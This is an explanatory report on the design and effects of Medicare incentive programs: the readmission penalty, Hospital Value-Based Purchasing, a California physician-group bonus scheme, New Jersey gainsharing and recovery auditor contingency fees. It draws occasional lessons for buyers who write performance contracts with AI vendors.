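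The readmission measure leaves out emergency visits and observation stays, which matters even if no hospital exploits the gap. In Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues' (2025) *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, which covers one Milwaukee health system from 2015 to 2023, these made up 27% of returns within 30 days. *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (2023) argues that the problem comes from hospitals using observation as Medicare's own rules require. CMS already has measures that would close most of the gap by counting the extra days patients spend in emergency departments, under observation or readmitted in the month after discharge. CMS's 2026 rule adds a diabetes version to those for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, but keeps them all in a program that pays hospitals for submitting data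 and not for the results, like report-only metrics in a vendor contract.

### Sicker patients on paper

A hospital can also lower its ratio by raising the expected number of readmissions. If the hospital in the example recorded enough additional diagnoses to raise the expected number from 100 to 105, it would owe no penalty, even though the same number of patients came back.

Patients started to look sicker after 2010. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Michigan attributed 63% of the reported fall in readmissions to the way hospitals coded diagnoses, according to the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation's *Hospital readmission reduction*. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody, Msall and colleagues, 2019) gives an explanation that doesn't require gaming, which is that the electronic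 claim form changed. In November 2010, 81% of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses, the most the form allowed. CMS then introduced a form with room for 25, and in January 2011, 70% of admissions listed eleven or more. Patients had not become sicker in two months, but statistical models treated them as sicker, so an unchanged number of readmissions looked like an improvement.

Ody and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the first nine diagnoses on each claim. With that limit, the yearly fall in the readmission rate sped up by 0.54 percentage points between the law's passage and the first penalties, 48% less than the 1.04 points found without it. Over those 30 months, the rate still fell 1.35 points beyond the earlier trend.

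Ody and colleagues then questioned whether the program had caused even this. Earlier studies had credited the program because readmissions fell by more percentage points for penalized conditions than for others. But penalized conditions had started from a higher rate, and anything that cuts all readmissions by the same proportion takes more points off a higher rate. In the figures from Zuckerman and colleagues, the readmission rate fell by 3.7 points (17%) for penalized conditions and 2.2 points (14%) for others. After both corrections, Ody and colleagues could not distinguish the penalized group from either of their comparison groups. They concluded that the program either had no effect or reduced readmissions everywhere by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested.

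Deliberate upcoding would have been hard in this program. CMS takes a patient's illnesses largely from claims over the previous twelve months and ignores many diagnoses that appear only during the stay in question, so a hospital would have had to plan ahead. The new form also had little effect on any one hospital's penalty, because nearly all hospitals adopted it at about the same time and CMS compares them with one another. The coding change mainly distorted evaluations of the program. But MedPAC thinks hospitals may also have kept coding more completely in later years, as more of their pay came to depend on it.

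Fewer admissions overall could also explain part of the fall. If people enter the hospital less often, they also enter it less often in the month after a discharge, even if hospitals do nothing differently when they send patients home. A Harvard-led team argued this in 2019, according to Medical Xpress' *Study offers alternative explanation for much-heralded decline in hospital readmission rates*.

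### Whether more patients died

The concern about deaths came mainly from data on heart failure patients. In an American Heart Association registry with 115,245 Medicare patients at 416 hospitals, readmissions within 30 days fell from 20.0% before the program to 18.4% after the penalties began, while deaths within 30 days rose from 7.2% to 8.6%. Nationally, between 2008 and 2014, readmissions among heart failure patients fell by 2.1 percentage points, while deaths in the month after discharge rose by 1.3 points. On that basis, the cardiologist Gregg Fonarow suggested that as many as 5,200 additional deaths in 2014 might be related to the program, MDedge reported.

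The national figures came from Dharmarajan and colleagues (2017), who drew nearly the opposite conclusion from them in *Association of Changing Hospital Readmission Rates With Mortality Rates After Hospital Discharge*. They estimated each hospital's monthly trends in readmissions and in deaths after discharge, and found that hospitals that reduced readmissions more tended to have slightly fewer deaths. The correlations between the two trends were weak but positive, at about 0.07 for heart failure and heart attacks and 0.11 for pneumonia. This is good evidence against the idea that the hospitals cutting readmissions most aggressively were endangering their patients, though it would miss any harm that spread evenly across all hospitals.

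Wadhera, Maddox and colleagues (2018), in *Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries*, looked for that kind of harm. They divided about eight million hospital stays from April 2005 to March 2015 into four 30-month periods, two before the law, one between the law and the penalties, and one after the penalties began. For heart failure, the death rate in the month after discharge rose by 0.27 percentage points between the first two periods, by another 0.49 points after the law and by another 0.52 points after the penalties began. For pneumonia, the increases were 0.04, 0.26 and 0.44 points. For heart attacks, the death rate fell after the law. Most of the increase for heart failure and pneumonia was among patients who died without being readmitted, as one would expect if hospitals were turning away people who needed a bed.

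*Association of the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program With Mortality During and After Hospitalization* (Khera et al., 2018) used similar Medicare records and found no effect on deaths after discharge. Khera and colleagues fitted a monthly trend to the years before the law and checked whether it changed when Congress passed the law or when the penalties began. For pneumonia, deaths after discharge had already been rising by 0.005 points a month, and the rate of increase did not change significantly at either date. The readmission rate had been roughly flat before the law and fell by 0.052 points a month after it.

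These teams disagree partly about what would have happened without the program. Nearly all general hospitals came under it at once, so before-and-after studies have to extend the earlier trend and treat any departure from it as the program's effect. Deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising, and Wadhera and colleagues count only the acceleration, about a quarter of a percentage point per period, or one patient in 400. If the rise was accelerating for other reasons, comparing averages over long periods would attribute that to the program. Khera and colleagues use monthly trends, which depend less on a single pair of averages but assume that deaths would have continued along a straight line.

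The studies also differ over when to start counting deaths. Hospitals had been sending patients home or to hospice earlier, so some people who would once have died on a ward died a week later somewhere else. That raises deaths after discharge and lowers deaths in the hospital, even if nobody dies sooner. In Khera and colleagues' pneumonia data, deaths in the hospital were falling by 0.010 points a month before the law, twice as fast as deaths after discharge were rising. When Wadhera and colleagues counted deaths within 45 days of admission, wherever they occurred, they found no significant increase linked to the penalties for any of the three conditions. This is their most important result for settling the dispute, and it considerably weakens their main finding. It doesn't fully settle the question for heart failure. In Khera and colleagues' data, deaths after discharge from heart failure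 rose by 1.8 points between 2006 and 2014 while deaths in the hospital fell by only 0.8, so earlier discharge explains less than half of the increase, although the increase began before the program.

Admitted patients also became sicker as doctors treated more mild cases outside the hospital, which raises death rates in ways that diagnosis codes capture poorly. The longer claim form could create the opposite error by making patients look sicker on paper. That would raise the expected number of deaths, so risk adjustment might hide a real increase.

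Atul Gupta avoided part of this problem in a 2021 study in the *American Economic Review*. The penalty puts more pressure on a hospital with a poor record than on one that is safely better than average, so he compared hospitals by the strength of their incentive. He attributed about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalty. About half of that effect came from better care, and the rest from hospitals admitting fewer of the patients who came back. Deaths within a year of the first stay fell. His result on selective admission seems inconsistent with the small effect that Wright and colleagues found, but they studied only observation stays, and a hospital can also send a patient home from the emergency department.

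MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018) similarly found that readmissions had fallen without a net increase in mortality. The evidence supports a real reduction in readmissions, but a smaller one than the government first reported, with some returning patients treated in settings that the measure ignores. A large increase in deaths is unlikely. A small increase among heart failure patients remains possible, because the before-and-after studies cannot distinguish a quarter-point change from the existing trend. The mortality payment deserves little credit for the outcome, because hospitals lost little money under it for each death. Doctors' reluctance to send sick patients home probably did more, and a buyer cannot count on an AI vendor's system to provide a similar safeguard.

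## Medicare's hospital score that combines many measures

The readmissions penalty ties a lot of money to one outcome. Another Medicare program, Hospital Value-Based Purchasing, spreads its money over about two dozen measures, from deaths after pneumonia to how quiet the wards are at night, and combines them into a score with no primary target. In principle this should discourage substitution, because a hospital that neglects one measure to improve another loses points. But the more measures a score contains, the less money each one carries, and some hospitals gain or lose nothing when a given result changes.

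### The Premier demonstration

Medicare first tried the idea in a demonstration with Premier, an alliance of hospitals that pools purchasing and data. *The adverse effect of incentives regulation in healthcare* (Besstremyannaya, 2015) describes the design. Of 613 hospitals already reporting their quality, 266 volunteered to have some of their pay depend on it, starting in 2003. The demonstration ran until 2009 and used 33 measures for heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia, heart bypass surgery, and hip and knee replacements. Most measured the process of care, such as whether heart failure patients went home with written instructions. Hospitals in the top tenth earned a 2% bonus, and those in the next tenth earned 1%. Hospitals in the bottom two tenths after three years faced penalties of 1% to 2%.

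The rewarded processes improved, especially at the hospitals that had started furthest behind, even though the bonuses went to the top performers and weak hospitals had little chance of earning one. The money may therefore have mattered less than the attention, or the weak hospitals may have had more room to improve.

*The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a 2009 study by Ryan that found the Premier program had no significant effect on deaths within 30 days among heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia or bypass patients. The study used Medicare records from 2000 to 2006. A later study compared 214 Premier hospitals, which had started several years earlier, with 975 that entered only the national program. The trade news site Healthcare Dive reported that by the end of 2013 the two groups did not differ significantly in process scores or deaths, and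 mortality had fallen to 9.9% in both.

### How results become a payment

The national program began in October 2012. Medicare withholds a share of every hospital's base payments and then pays the whole pool back according to the hospitals' scores. The share was 1% in the first year and rose by a quarter of a percentage point a year to 2% in fiscal year 2017. The pool came to about $1.9 billion in 2019, according to *Medicare Beneficiaries' Perspectives on the Quality of Hospital Care*. A hospital can get back less than Medicare withheld from it, the same amount, or more.

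In the first year, twelve process measures made up 70% of the score and eight patient-survey measures made up 30%. Medicare later added outcomes and spending. The score now has four domains: clinical care (mainly death rates), safety, patients' experience, and efficiency (Medicare's spending on the patient). *Global Advances in Value-Based Payment and Their Implications for Global Health Management*, which describes the program as of about 2018, reports a weight of 25% for each domain and 24 measures in all. The rule for fiscal year 2027 added no measures, according to McDermott+'s *CMS releases FY 2027 IPPS final rule*.

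For each measure, Medicare sets a threshold (the middle hospital's result in an earlier period) and a benchmark (the average of the top tenth). It then awards points in two ways:

achievement = 9 × (result − threshold) / (benchmark − threshold) + 0.5

improvement = 10 × (result − earlier result) / (benchmark − earlier result) − 0.5

Medicare rounds the achievement and improvement scores to whole numbers and counts the larger. A hospital at or above the benchmark gets 10 points for achievement, and one below the threshold gets none. A hospital can get at most 9 points for improvement. Suppose the measure is the share of patients who say their nurses always communicated well, with a threshold of 64% and a benchmark of 80%.

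| Hospital | Earlier result | New result | Achievement | Improvement | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 72% | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 72% | 72% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 55% | 58% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 86% | 81% | 10 | – | 10 |

The improvement points give weak hospitals something to aim for, which the Premier bonuses did not. Hospital D got worse but still earned the maximum.

Medicare converts the points in each domain to a percentage, weights the domains, and arrives at a total score from 0 to 100. The hospital's base payments are then multiplied by:

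1 + (slope × score / 100 − 1) × share withheld

Medicare sets the slope each year so that the payouts use up the pool. The slope was 1.94 in the first year and 2.58 in the third (Besstremyannaya and Golovan, 2019, *Physician's altruism in incentive contracts*). With a slope of 2.5 and 2% withheld, a hospital breaks even at a score of 40. A score of 30 costs it 0.5% of its base payments, and a score of 50 earns it 0.5%. Each point is worth $25,000 to a hospital with $50 million in base payments.

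### What one more death costs a hospital

*Economic Incentives in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (Norton, 2024) describes how Norton and his colleagues used this formula to calculate what a single patient's outcome is worth to a hospital. They treated Medicare's payment for a patient as the sum of the fixed payment for the diagnosis and the change in the hospital's later payments that results from the patient's outcome. To find that change, they added one hypothetical death to a hospital's record and recalculated its death rate, points, total score and bonus percentage. They then applied the new percentage to the hospital's Medicare payments and discounted the result, because the bonus arrives about two years after the care.

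About a third of hospitals lost no money for one more death. Among the rest, the median hospital gained less than $10,000 by avoiding a death, and a few gained as much as $40,000. In the heart failure example in the section on readmissions, one excess readmission cost a hospital up to $35,000.

The zeros come from flat stretches in the formula, where a small change in a hospital's result does not change its points. A hospital well below the threshold that has not improved earns no points, and a slightly better or worse result would not change that. A hospital above the benchmark cannot earn more points by improving. Rounding creates smaller flat stretches in between. For example, hospital A in the table would have earned 7 points at either 73% or 74%.

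Norton also compared how the score treats deaths and spending. A hospital can earn the same points by saving lives or by costing Medicare less, so the formula implies an exchange rate between them. On average, a hospital would have to save Medicare $1.2 million to earn as many points as it would for one additional year of healthy life among its patients. Health economists usually value such a year at $50,000 to $200,000, so Norton concludes that the program overvalues quality relative to savings. The exchange rate covers only the relative value of the two measures, so it offers limited reassurance to a buyer who worries that a spending measure would crowd out patient care. The hospital is rewarded in points, which are worth too little to pay for much improvement on either measure.

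Norton and his colleagues then calculated, for each measure, how much a hospital's total score would rise if it moved up a tenth of the national ranking, and tested whether hospitals with more to gain improved more over the following year. On seven of the 15 measures, hospitals with more to gain did improve significantly more.

*Moneyball in Medicare* (Norton, Lawton and Li, 2020) examines how improvement at about 2,700 hospitals from 2015 to 2018 varied with the size of their financial incentive. It covers survival after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and Medicare's spending per patient. The largest difference was between hospitals with no incentive and those with any incentive, though larger incentives brought further improvement. The paper recommends changing the formula so that nearly every hospital has something to gain on each measure. Some of the gap between no incentive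 and a small one may be due to chance, because hospitals at the top of a ranking have no incentive left and are also the most likely to slip back by chance.

### Little change on average

Studies that compared hospitals in the program with hospitals outside it found much less improvement. Andrew Ryan and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared participating hospitals with critical access hospitals, small rural hospitals that the program excludes, after matching them on earlier results. Over the first four years, process scores improved by 0.08 standard deviations more at participating hospitals, while patient experience scores improved by 0.09 standard deviations less. Neither difference was statistically significant. Pneumonia mortality fell by 0.43 percentage points more in the program, but mortality from heart attacks and heart failure did not change significantly.

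The heart attack estimate is imprecise, compatible with anything from a reduction of 1.7 points to an increase of 1.2. The exempt hospitals are also small, and one of the study's comparisons had only 31 of them. But Figueroa and colleagues (2016) reached a similar result with records of 2.4 million patients from 2008 to 2013. Healthcare Dive reported that deaths from the same three conditions fell by 0.13% a quarter at the 2,919 hospitals in the program and by 0.14% a quarter at the others. *Combined impact of Medicare's hospital pay for performance programs* examined this program, the readmissions penalty and a third scheme together in 14 states from 2007 to 2016, and found no consistent improvement in the care they targeted.

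Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association said Ryan's result was unsurprising because the measures had been public for years before Medicare tied payment to them (AHA, 2017). If she is right, hospitals had already made the easy improvements before the payments could prompt them. Norton and colleagues likewise note that Medicare often dropped measures because many hospitals had already reached the top score.

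These averages are consistent with the evidence that hospitals respond to incentives. Norton's studies compare participating hospitals with one another, so they can find a response even if the program achieves nothing overall, as long as some hospitals improve while others decline. Besstremyannaya found this pattern in the patient survey by estimating the program's effect separately at different points of the ranking, using data on 4,048 hospitals from 2008 to 2013. On most survey questions, scores rose among the weakest hospitals and fell in the upper half, with the clearest declines at the very top.

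She gives two reasons. A hospital above the benchmark gets no reward for further effort, so it can let its results slip to the benchmark. A hospital that was already good also gets extra money for what it was doing anyway, which may weaken its drive to do more. Her data covered only two years under the program, and she cautions that her estimates show the direction of the effects but not their size. The results for the process measures were too uneven to support a firm conclusion. The later paper with Golovan uses data up to 2017 and corrects for the tendency of extreme results to drift back toward the average. It again finds declines among the best hospitals, with larger declines in the kinds of quality that benefit patients most directly. It suggests that payment displaced some of the professional motivation that had made those hospitals good.

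A fixed benchmark in a vendor contract would invite the same slide, as the 90% gate did in the 100-hour example.

### Dilution

Dilution is the loss of force that a payment suffers when a buyer divides it among many measures. If *N* measures have equal weights, the most that any one of them can move a hospital's pay is

slope × share withheld / *N*

With a slope of 2.5 and 2% of pay withheld, a hospital can lose 2% at a score of zero or gain 3% at a perfect score, a range of 5 percentage points. If the 24 measures were weighted equally, each could move pay by about 0.2 points. The actual weights differ because the four domains contain different numbers of measures.

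Suppose the hospital with $50 million in base payments could raise its result on one measure by three points out of ten by hiring a nurse for $90,000 a year. With 24 measures, those three points bring in about $31,000, which is less than the nurse costs. With four measures and the same total amount of Medicare money at stake, they bring in $187,500.

Adding measures also brings hospitals' total scores closer together, because a hospital that is good at some things and poor at others ends up near the middle. If scores on a single measure typically vary by about three points out of ten, and the measures are unrelated, the average of 24 measures varies by only 0.6. In this example, about nine hospitals in ten would end up within half a percent of breaking even. The GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that most actual bonuses and penalties were also below half of one percent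 in each of the early years. It saw no noticeable shift in most quality trends, and hospital officials told its auditors that the program had reinforced work they were already doing but had not led to major changes.

Justin Dimick, the senior author of Ryan's study, blamed incentives that were probably too small and measures too complex for doctors to act on, as Thomas reported in *Study* for the university's news service. The two problems reinforce each other. A hospital manager with 24 measures, each with its own threshold, benchmark and rounding, would need expert help to work out which improvements would currently raise the hospital's payment. Results also take about two years to affect payment.

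*Measuring the State Dependence Effect in Hospital Payment Adjustment* found that a hospital's bonus or penalty in one year helps predict its result the next year, and that hospitals with more employees were more likely to earn a bonus. A persistent advantage could reflect real differences in quality, but it also means that much of the money depends on the type of hospital rather than on anything the hospital has changed.

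Norton and colleagues' finding about small incentives complicates the case against dilution. If any positive incentive produces a jump, a buyer could do well with many small ones. But the incentive has to be above zero, and a score with thresholds and rounding leaves many hospitals with no incentive on any given measure. Hospitals also have doctors and nurses who want better results and may need only a reason to pay attention to a particular one. An AI vendor may not have staff like that.

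### Rewarded care that got worse in California

The studies above provide little evidence on what happened to work that Medicare did not pay for. *Can You Get What You Pay For?* (Mullen, Frank and Rosenthal, 2009) tested this among groups of doctors in California. In 2002, PacifiCare, a large insurer, announced bonuses for five measures of care. A group earned about 68 cents per Medicare patient per quarter for each target it met, and the targets were the previous year's 75th percentile. The average group could earn about $30,000 a year, and PacifiCare accounted for 15% of such groups' revenue. In 2003, PacifiCare and five other insurers began a joint program that covered about 60% of the groups' revenue and raised the possible bonus roughly tenfold. Most of the insurers paid according to rank, and some rewarded groups well below the 75th percentile.

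PacifiCare had collected the same data for years, so Mullen and colleagues could compare the California groups with PacifiCare groups in Oregon and Washington, where the insurer published results but paid no bonuses. They followed 14 measures, nine of which were tied to a bonus at some point.

PacifiCare's own bonuses had no detectable effect on the three rewarded measures whose targets the groups had a real chance of reaching. For childhood immunization, the target was 45% and the best group had managed about 15%, so no group had a realistic chance of earning the bonus. After the larger joint program began, cervical cancer screening rose by 3.5 percentage points in the first year and 6 in the second, relative to the northwestern groups. It was the only one of the joint program's six original measures to improve consistently.

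Other measures declined. The use of recommended antibiotics, which PacifiCare had just started to reward with its small bonus, fell by 2.8 points compared with the Northwest. Appropriate use of antibiotics, which nobody rewarded, fell by two to four points. Prescribing of the right asthma drugs also fell, even though it carried a large bonus. Screening for chlamydia fell by two to five points and began to recover when the insurers started rewarding it in 2004.

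Mullen and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the groups produced each result. Five of the six measures in the joint program depended mainly on finding the right patients and getting them to come in, which an office can do with reminders. The measures that fell mostly depended on doctors' prescribing decisions. On this account, the groups put their effort into scheduling, where most of the money was, and even a well-paid prescribing measure suffered because it was the only one in the program. Sherry's analysis of competing rewards predicts that this can happen.

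The evidence for this account is uneven. Asthma prescribing fell by about eight points in California, but the fall was only two points, and not significant, when compared with the Northwest, where just seven groups had data. The antibiotic comparison rests on five groups there. Two insurers also began to reward generic prescribing, which may have contributed to the fall because most of the asthma drugs were sold only as brands. Chlamydia screening also fell, which the scheduling explanation does not predict. It should have benefited from better reminders, since the offices were already contacting many of the same women for cervical screening. The overall conclusion is that the program, which paid more than $122 million in bonuses in 2004, brought neither a major improvement in care nor a notable disruption.

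### Patient satisfaction as a paid measure

Patients' survey answers make up a quarter of the Medicare score. Hospitals send a standard survey to people they have discharged, and the formula counts only the best possible answers. For questions about how often nurses communicated well or the room was clean, only "always" counts, not "usually".

Unlike the other domains, the survey bases 20 of its 100 possible points on whichever of its eight topics the hospital does worst on. The other 80 come from all eight topics. If even the worst result is at or above the national threshold, the hospital earns all 20 points. If any topic is at the level of the worst hospital in the country, it earns none of them, however well it does on the other seven. This counteracts dilution by tying extra money to the most neglected topic, and a buyer could do the same for a vendor with several balancing metrics.

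Few patients can tell whether a prescription was appropriate, as Richardson noted, so a satisfaction measure can reward treatment that they want but shouldn't have. The same problem affects customers' ratings of an AI support service. One of Medicare's eight topics was how often staff had kept the patient's pain well controlled, and many doctors feared that hospitals would raise their scores by prescribing more opioids. A patient who left the hospital comfortable would answer "always", and any addiction would appear months later and not count in any measure that affected the hospital's pay.

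Under the first year's terms, the pain topic could add at most 3 points to the total score, worth about $29,000 to the hospital with $50 million in base payments. If pain was the hospital's worst topic, the extra 20 survey points could be worth up to another $58,000. Payments this small gave a hospital little reason to change how its doctors prescribed, but a manager who tied doctors' own bonuses to the survey could give those doctors a much stronger reason.

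Besstremyannaya estimates that under the program, the share of patients who said their pain was always well controlled rose at the weakest hospitals and fell at those in the upper half of the ranking. Scores on most other topics followed the same pattern. This is some evidence that hospitals didn't generally prescribe more painkillers to please patients, but she didn't measure prescribing, and the hospitals whose scores rose could have improved them with more opioids or with better care.

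CMS removed the pain topic from the payment formula starting in fiscal year 2018. The agency said it knew of no study linking the pain scores to opioid prescribing and was acting out of caution. The change removed any reward the formula may have given for overprescribing, along with its only penalty for leaving patients in pain.

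## Two earlier schemes that paid a share of Medicare savings

The hospital programs above adjust pay according to measured results such as waits, readmissions and deaths. Two other programs paid participants a share of the money they saved. In New Jersey, hospitals gave doctors bonuses for reducing the cost of treating Medicare patients. Nationally, Medicare has paid private firms called Recovery Audit Contractors a percentage of the improper payments they find in past bills, and it takes back the fee if a decision is overturned on appeal. WISeR has a similar fee and clawback. The New Jersey and Recovery Audit programs both had rules to prevent abuse, and some of the rules worked much better than others.

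### New Jersey's bonuses for cheaper patients

Medicare pays a hospital a fixed sum for each admitted patient, based on the diagnosis, but pays doctors for each service. The hospital therefore profits when doctors provide fewer services, but the doctors earn less. Federal law normally forbids hospitals to pay doctors for limiting the care of Medicare patients. Under a waiver, twelve New Jersey hospitals made such payments from July 2009 to July 2012. Eight of them continued until March 2013, and the program then grew to 23 hospitals. Medicare's payments to the hospitals stayed the same, so any savings on treatment went to the hospitals, which gave the doctors a share.

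Alexander (2017), in *How do Doctors Respond to Incentives?*, describes how the hospitals set the bonuses. The program sorted patients into types by diagnosis and by four levels of severity, so that "hip joint replacement, severity level two" was one type. Each type had a maximum bonus, equal to a tenth of the average gap between what such patients cost and a low benchmark, the cost that the cheapest quarter of cases stayed below. (The share was 12.5% according to Greenwald, Adamache and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of the Medicare Physician Hospital Collaboration Demonstration*, which CMS commissioned.) The maximum averaged $444 for a non-surgical patient and $702 for a surgical one. The doctor then earned a fraction of it:

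bonus = maximum × (90th percentile cost − actual cost) / (90th percentile cost − benchmark cost)

In Greenwald and colleagues' example, the 90th percentile is $15,000, the benchmark is $10,000 and the doctor's cost is $12,000, so the doctor earns 60% of the maximum. Doctors earned no more for going below the benchmark, a rule meant to discourage skimping on care. Doctors whose costs were above the 90th percentile paid no penalty. In the first two years, part of the money also went to doctors who improved on their own past costs.

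Suppose a doctor has two non-surgical patients of the same type. One is otherwise healthy and will cost $10,000. The other has several chronic illnesses that the type doesn't capture and will cost $15,000. The doctor earns the full $444 for admitting the first and nothing for admitting the second, even if the doctor treats both as before the bonus. Because only participating hospitals paid the bonus, and only for admitted patients, a doctor could also earn more by admitting healthy patients who might otherwise have gone home, or by sending healthy patients to those hospitals.

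### Healthier patients, unchanged costs

Alexander looked for these responses in the records of about 1.7 million Medicare admissions in New Jersey from 2006 to 2013. More than a third of the doctors worked both at hospitals that paid the bonus and at hospitals that didn't, so she could compare the same doctor's patients in both places, before and after the bonuses began. To measure health in a way the bonus formula did not already use, she combined the illnesses recorded at each patient's earlier hospital visits into the Charlson index, which weights 17 conditions by the risk of death.

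The index for non-surgical patients at participating hospitals fell by 0.09 relative to the other hospitals, from an average of 2.67. The fall was just as large among patients of the same type. Doctors could tell which patients within a type would be cheap to treat, even though the types were supposed to make patients comparable. Alexander found no sign that doctors exaggerated how ill patients were to move them into other types.

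She then separated selection of which patients to admit from selection of which hospital to send them to. Doctors can't send a patient who arrives in one hospital's emergency department to another hospital to earn a bonus, so if the patients admitted this way became healthier, the change has to come from decisions about whom to admit. Their index fell by 0.07 to 0.08. For patients who came by other routes with conditions that nearly always lead to admission, doctors could choose only the hospital, and the index fell by 0.10 to 0.13, although this estimate is less precise. The mix of surgical patients changed little. Surgeons have less discretion over admission, and their patients vary less in health, so low-cost patients are harder to identify.

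The bonuses did not lower costs. After adjusting for health, Alexander found that non-surgical patients cost $335 more under the program and surgical patients $880 more, though neither difference was statistically significant. Stays did not get reliably shorter, and doctors ordered as many scans as before. Comparing each doctor's patients across hospitals would miss the effect if doctors cut costs everywhere they worked, so she also compared doctors by the share of their patients treated at participating hospitals before the program started. Average costs rose by $268 per patient for a doctor who worked only at participating hospitals. Doctors may have ordered extra tests to justify unnecessary admissions, but the data are too noisy to confirm that.

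An early evaluation had nevertheless called the program a success. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal agency, reported in an article that the cost per admission had fallen by 8%. A trade article, *Gainsharing program alters physician behavior* (2014), put the savings at $113 million and the bonuses at $19 million. The evaluation had compared admitted patients at participating hospitals before and after the bonuses began. Alexander repeated that comparison for non-surgical patients and found a saving of $420 each. When she adjusted for patients' health and added the other hospitals, she instead found an increase of about $600, which was not statistically significant. CMS did not publish an evaluation with comparison hospitals until September 2014, when the larger program had been running for more than a year. A buyer will make the same mistake if it lets a vendor influence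 which cases it handles and then compares the average cost per case before and after.

### What New Jersey's safeguards caught

The program did not allow total admissions to rise. It also flagged a doctor for review if admissions rose by 10%, if the length of stays changed by 20%, or if the doctor's case mix (the average seriousness of the recorded diagnoses) changed by more than 5%. Doctors who also worked elsewhere could earn bonuses on no more patients than they had admitted to the participating hospital the year before. Alexander points out that the program had not specified the consequences of a flag, and that a doctor could admit more patients one year to raise the limit on bonuses the next.

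She found no increase in total admissions, so the rule limiting them seems to have held. But if doctors admitted healthier patients without admitting more overall, some sicker patients whom they would once have admitted must have received less intensive care. The rule didn't stop doctors from changing whom they admitted, and the case-mix flag probably couldn't detect the change, because doctors were selecting patients within the diagnosis groups used to calculate the flag.

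One safeguard, a set of minimum standards that doctors had to meet before they could collect the full bonus, did change behavior. Greenwald and colleagues visited six hospitals that stayed in the program after the first three years, and all six had this kind of gate. Some standards covered the quality of care and others covered paperwork, such as completing medical records on time. Hospital managers said that doctors who lost all or much of a bonus over paperwork usually did better by the next six-month period. Most doctors received $2,000 to $4,000 per period, which was enough to matter, and finishing a chart is entirely within a doctor's control. Doctors at two of the hospitals resented the standards as a "gotcha". The improvement that managers described was in paperwork, so it is weak evidence that a gate would protect patients.

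The bonus formula also cost some hospitals money. Hospitals paid a bonus on each low-cost case but deducted nothing for expensive ones, so a doctor whose average costs had not fallen could still collect. Early on, about a third of the twelve hospitals told Greenwald and colleagues that they had saved nothing overall after counting all the program's costs. The twelve paid out $15.7 million in three years.

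### Auditors paid a percentage

Medicare traditionally gave its contractors a fixed annual budget, but Congress required that recovery auditors be paid a contingency fee, a percentage of whatever they recover. Critics said this encouraged the auditors to deny claims aggressively, according to the Congressional Research Service (2009). After a trial in six states from 2005 to 2008, CMS hired four firms in 2009, each covering about a quarter of the country. They review bills Medicare paid up to three years earlier, looking for treatment that was unnecessary, poorly documented or wrongly coded. Because the patient has already been treated, a wrong denial takes money from the hospital or doctor but doesn't delay care.

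CMS's *Recovery Auditing in Medicare Fee-For-Service for Fiscal Year 2015* gives the auditors' fees as 9.0% to 12.5% of the amount corrected, or 14.0% to 17.5% for medical equipment. The auditors earn the same percentage whether they find that Medicare paid a provider too much or too little. In 2010 and 2011 they judged half of the claims they reviewed to be improper, for a total of $1.3 billion, according to a 2013 report by the health department's inspector general, *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractors and CMS's Actions To Address Improper Payments*. In the same two years they referred six cases of possible fraud to CMS, and their fee did not reward referrals.

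The national program corrected $92.3 million in fiscal year 2010, its first year, according to the trade magazine The O&P EDGE. The table covers later years. Its figures come from CMS's annual reports to Congress, some of them as summarized in Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress*, ACDIS's *CMS report to Congress highlights recovery auditing program* and Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare auditors saved program $214M in FY 2016*.

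| Fiscal year | Total corrected | Repaid to providers | Share repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $939 million | $142 million | 15% |
| 2013 | $3.75 billion | $102 million | 3% |
| 2014 | $2.57 billion | $173 million | 7% |
| 2015 | $441 million | $81 million | 18% |
| 2016 | $474 million | $69 million | 15% |

Between 2011 and 2013, the total quadrupled while the amount repaid to providers fell. Providers probably overcharge more often than they undercharge, so an even split was unlikely. But paying an auditor the same percentage for both kinds of error doesn't make it look equally hard for both if one kind is larger or easier to find.

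### The returned fee

The national program required an auditor to return its fee if a provider overturned the decision at any level of appeal. An auditor with a 10% fee would earn $1,000 for denying a $10,000 hospital stay. In 2010 and 2011, providers appealed 6% of denials and hospitals won 44% of their appeals, according to the inspector general's figures as reported by DecisionHealth. At those rates, the auditor would lose its fee on fewer than 3 in 100 such denials and keep an average of about $974 per denial. Even if providers had appealed 40% of denials and won 70% of the appeals, it would have kept an average of $720.

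As with the clawback in the 100-hour example, losing only the fee left the auditor little worse off than if it had approved the claim, so almost any doubtful denial was worth trying. A penalty on top of the returned fee would change that. If the penalty is *k* times the fee, a denial pays only when the chance that it will stand is above

k / (1 + k)

With a penalty equal to the fee, the auditor needs to be more than 50% sure that its finding will stand. With a penalty of four times the fee, it needs to be more than 80% sure. A wrong finding also stands if the provider never appeals, so a buyer who expects few appeals has to set the penalty higher.

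### Why hospitals and CMS quote different appeal rates

Hospitals that criticized the auditors cited surveys in which they reported appealing at least 40% of denials and winning 70% of the appeals, according to California Healthline's *OIG*. CMS's figures for fiscal year 2013 were 30.7% and 18.1%, as Snell reported. Both sets of figures can be correct because hospitals and CMS count different things.

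CMS counts each decision separately at each level of appeal. A hospital that loses at the first two levels and then wins before a judge gets its money back, but CMS records two losses and one win. Dismissed appeals also count in the total. In fiscal year 2015, providers won 63,647 of 170,482 decisions, or 37.3%. Excluding appeals that were dismissed or sent back to a lower level, they won 48%. The rate also varied by type of claim, from 22% for claims that were mainly hospital bills to 70% for doctors' and outpatient bills. The hospitals' figures have a weakness too, because hospitals reported them and those with the most grievances had the most reason to respond.

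CMS argues that a reversal doesn't prove the auditor wrong. A provider may send a missing document, or fix a billing code and resubmit. The judges who hear third-level appeals also don't have to follow CMS's manuals, as the auditors do. This is a fair point about accuracy, but a hospital that provided necessary care and filed its records badly still had to appeal to keep its money.

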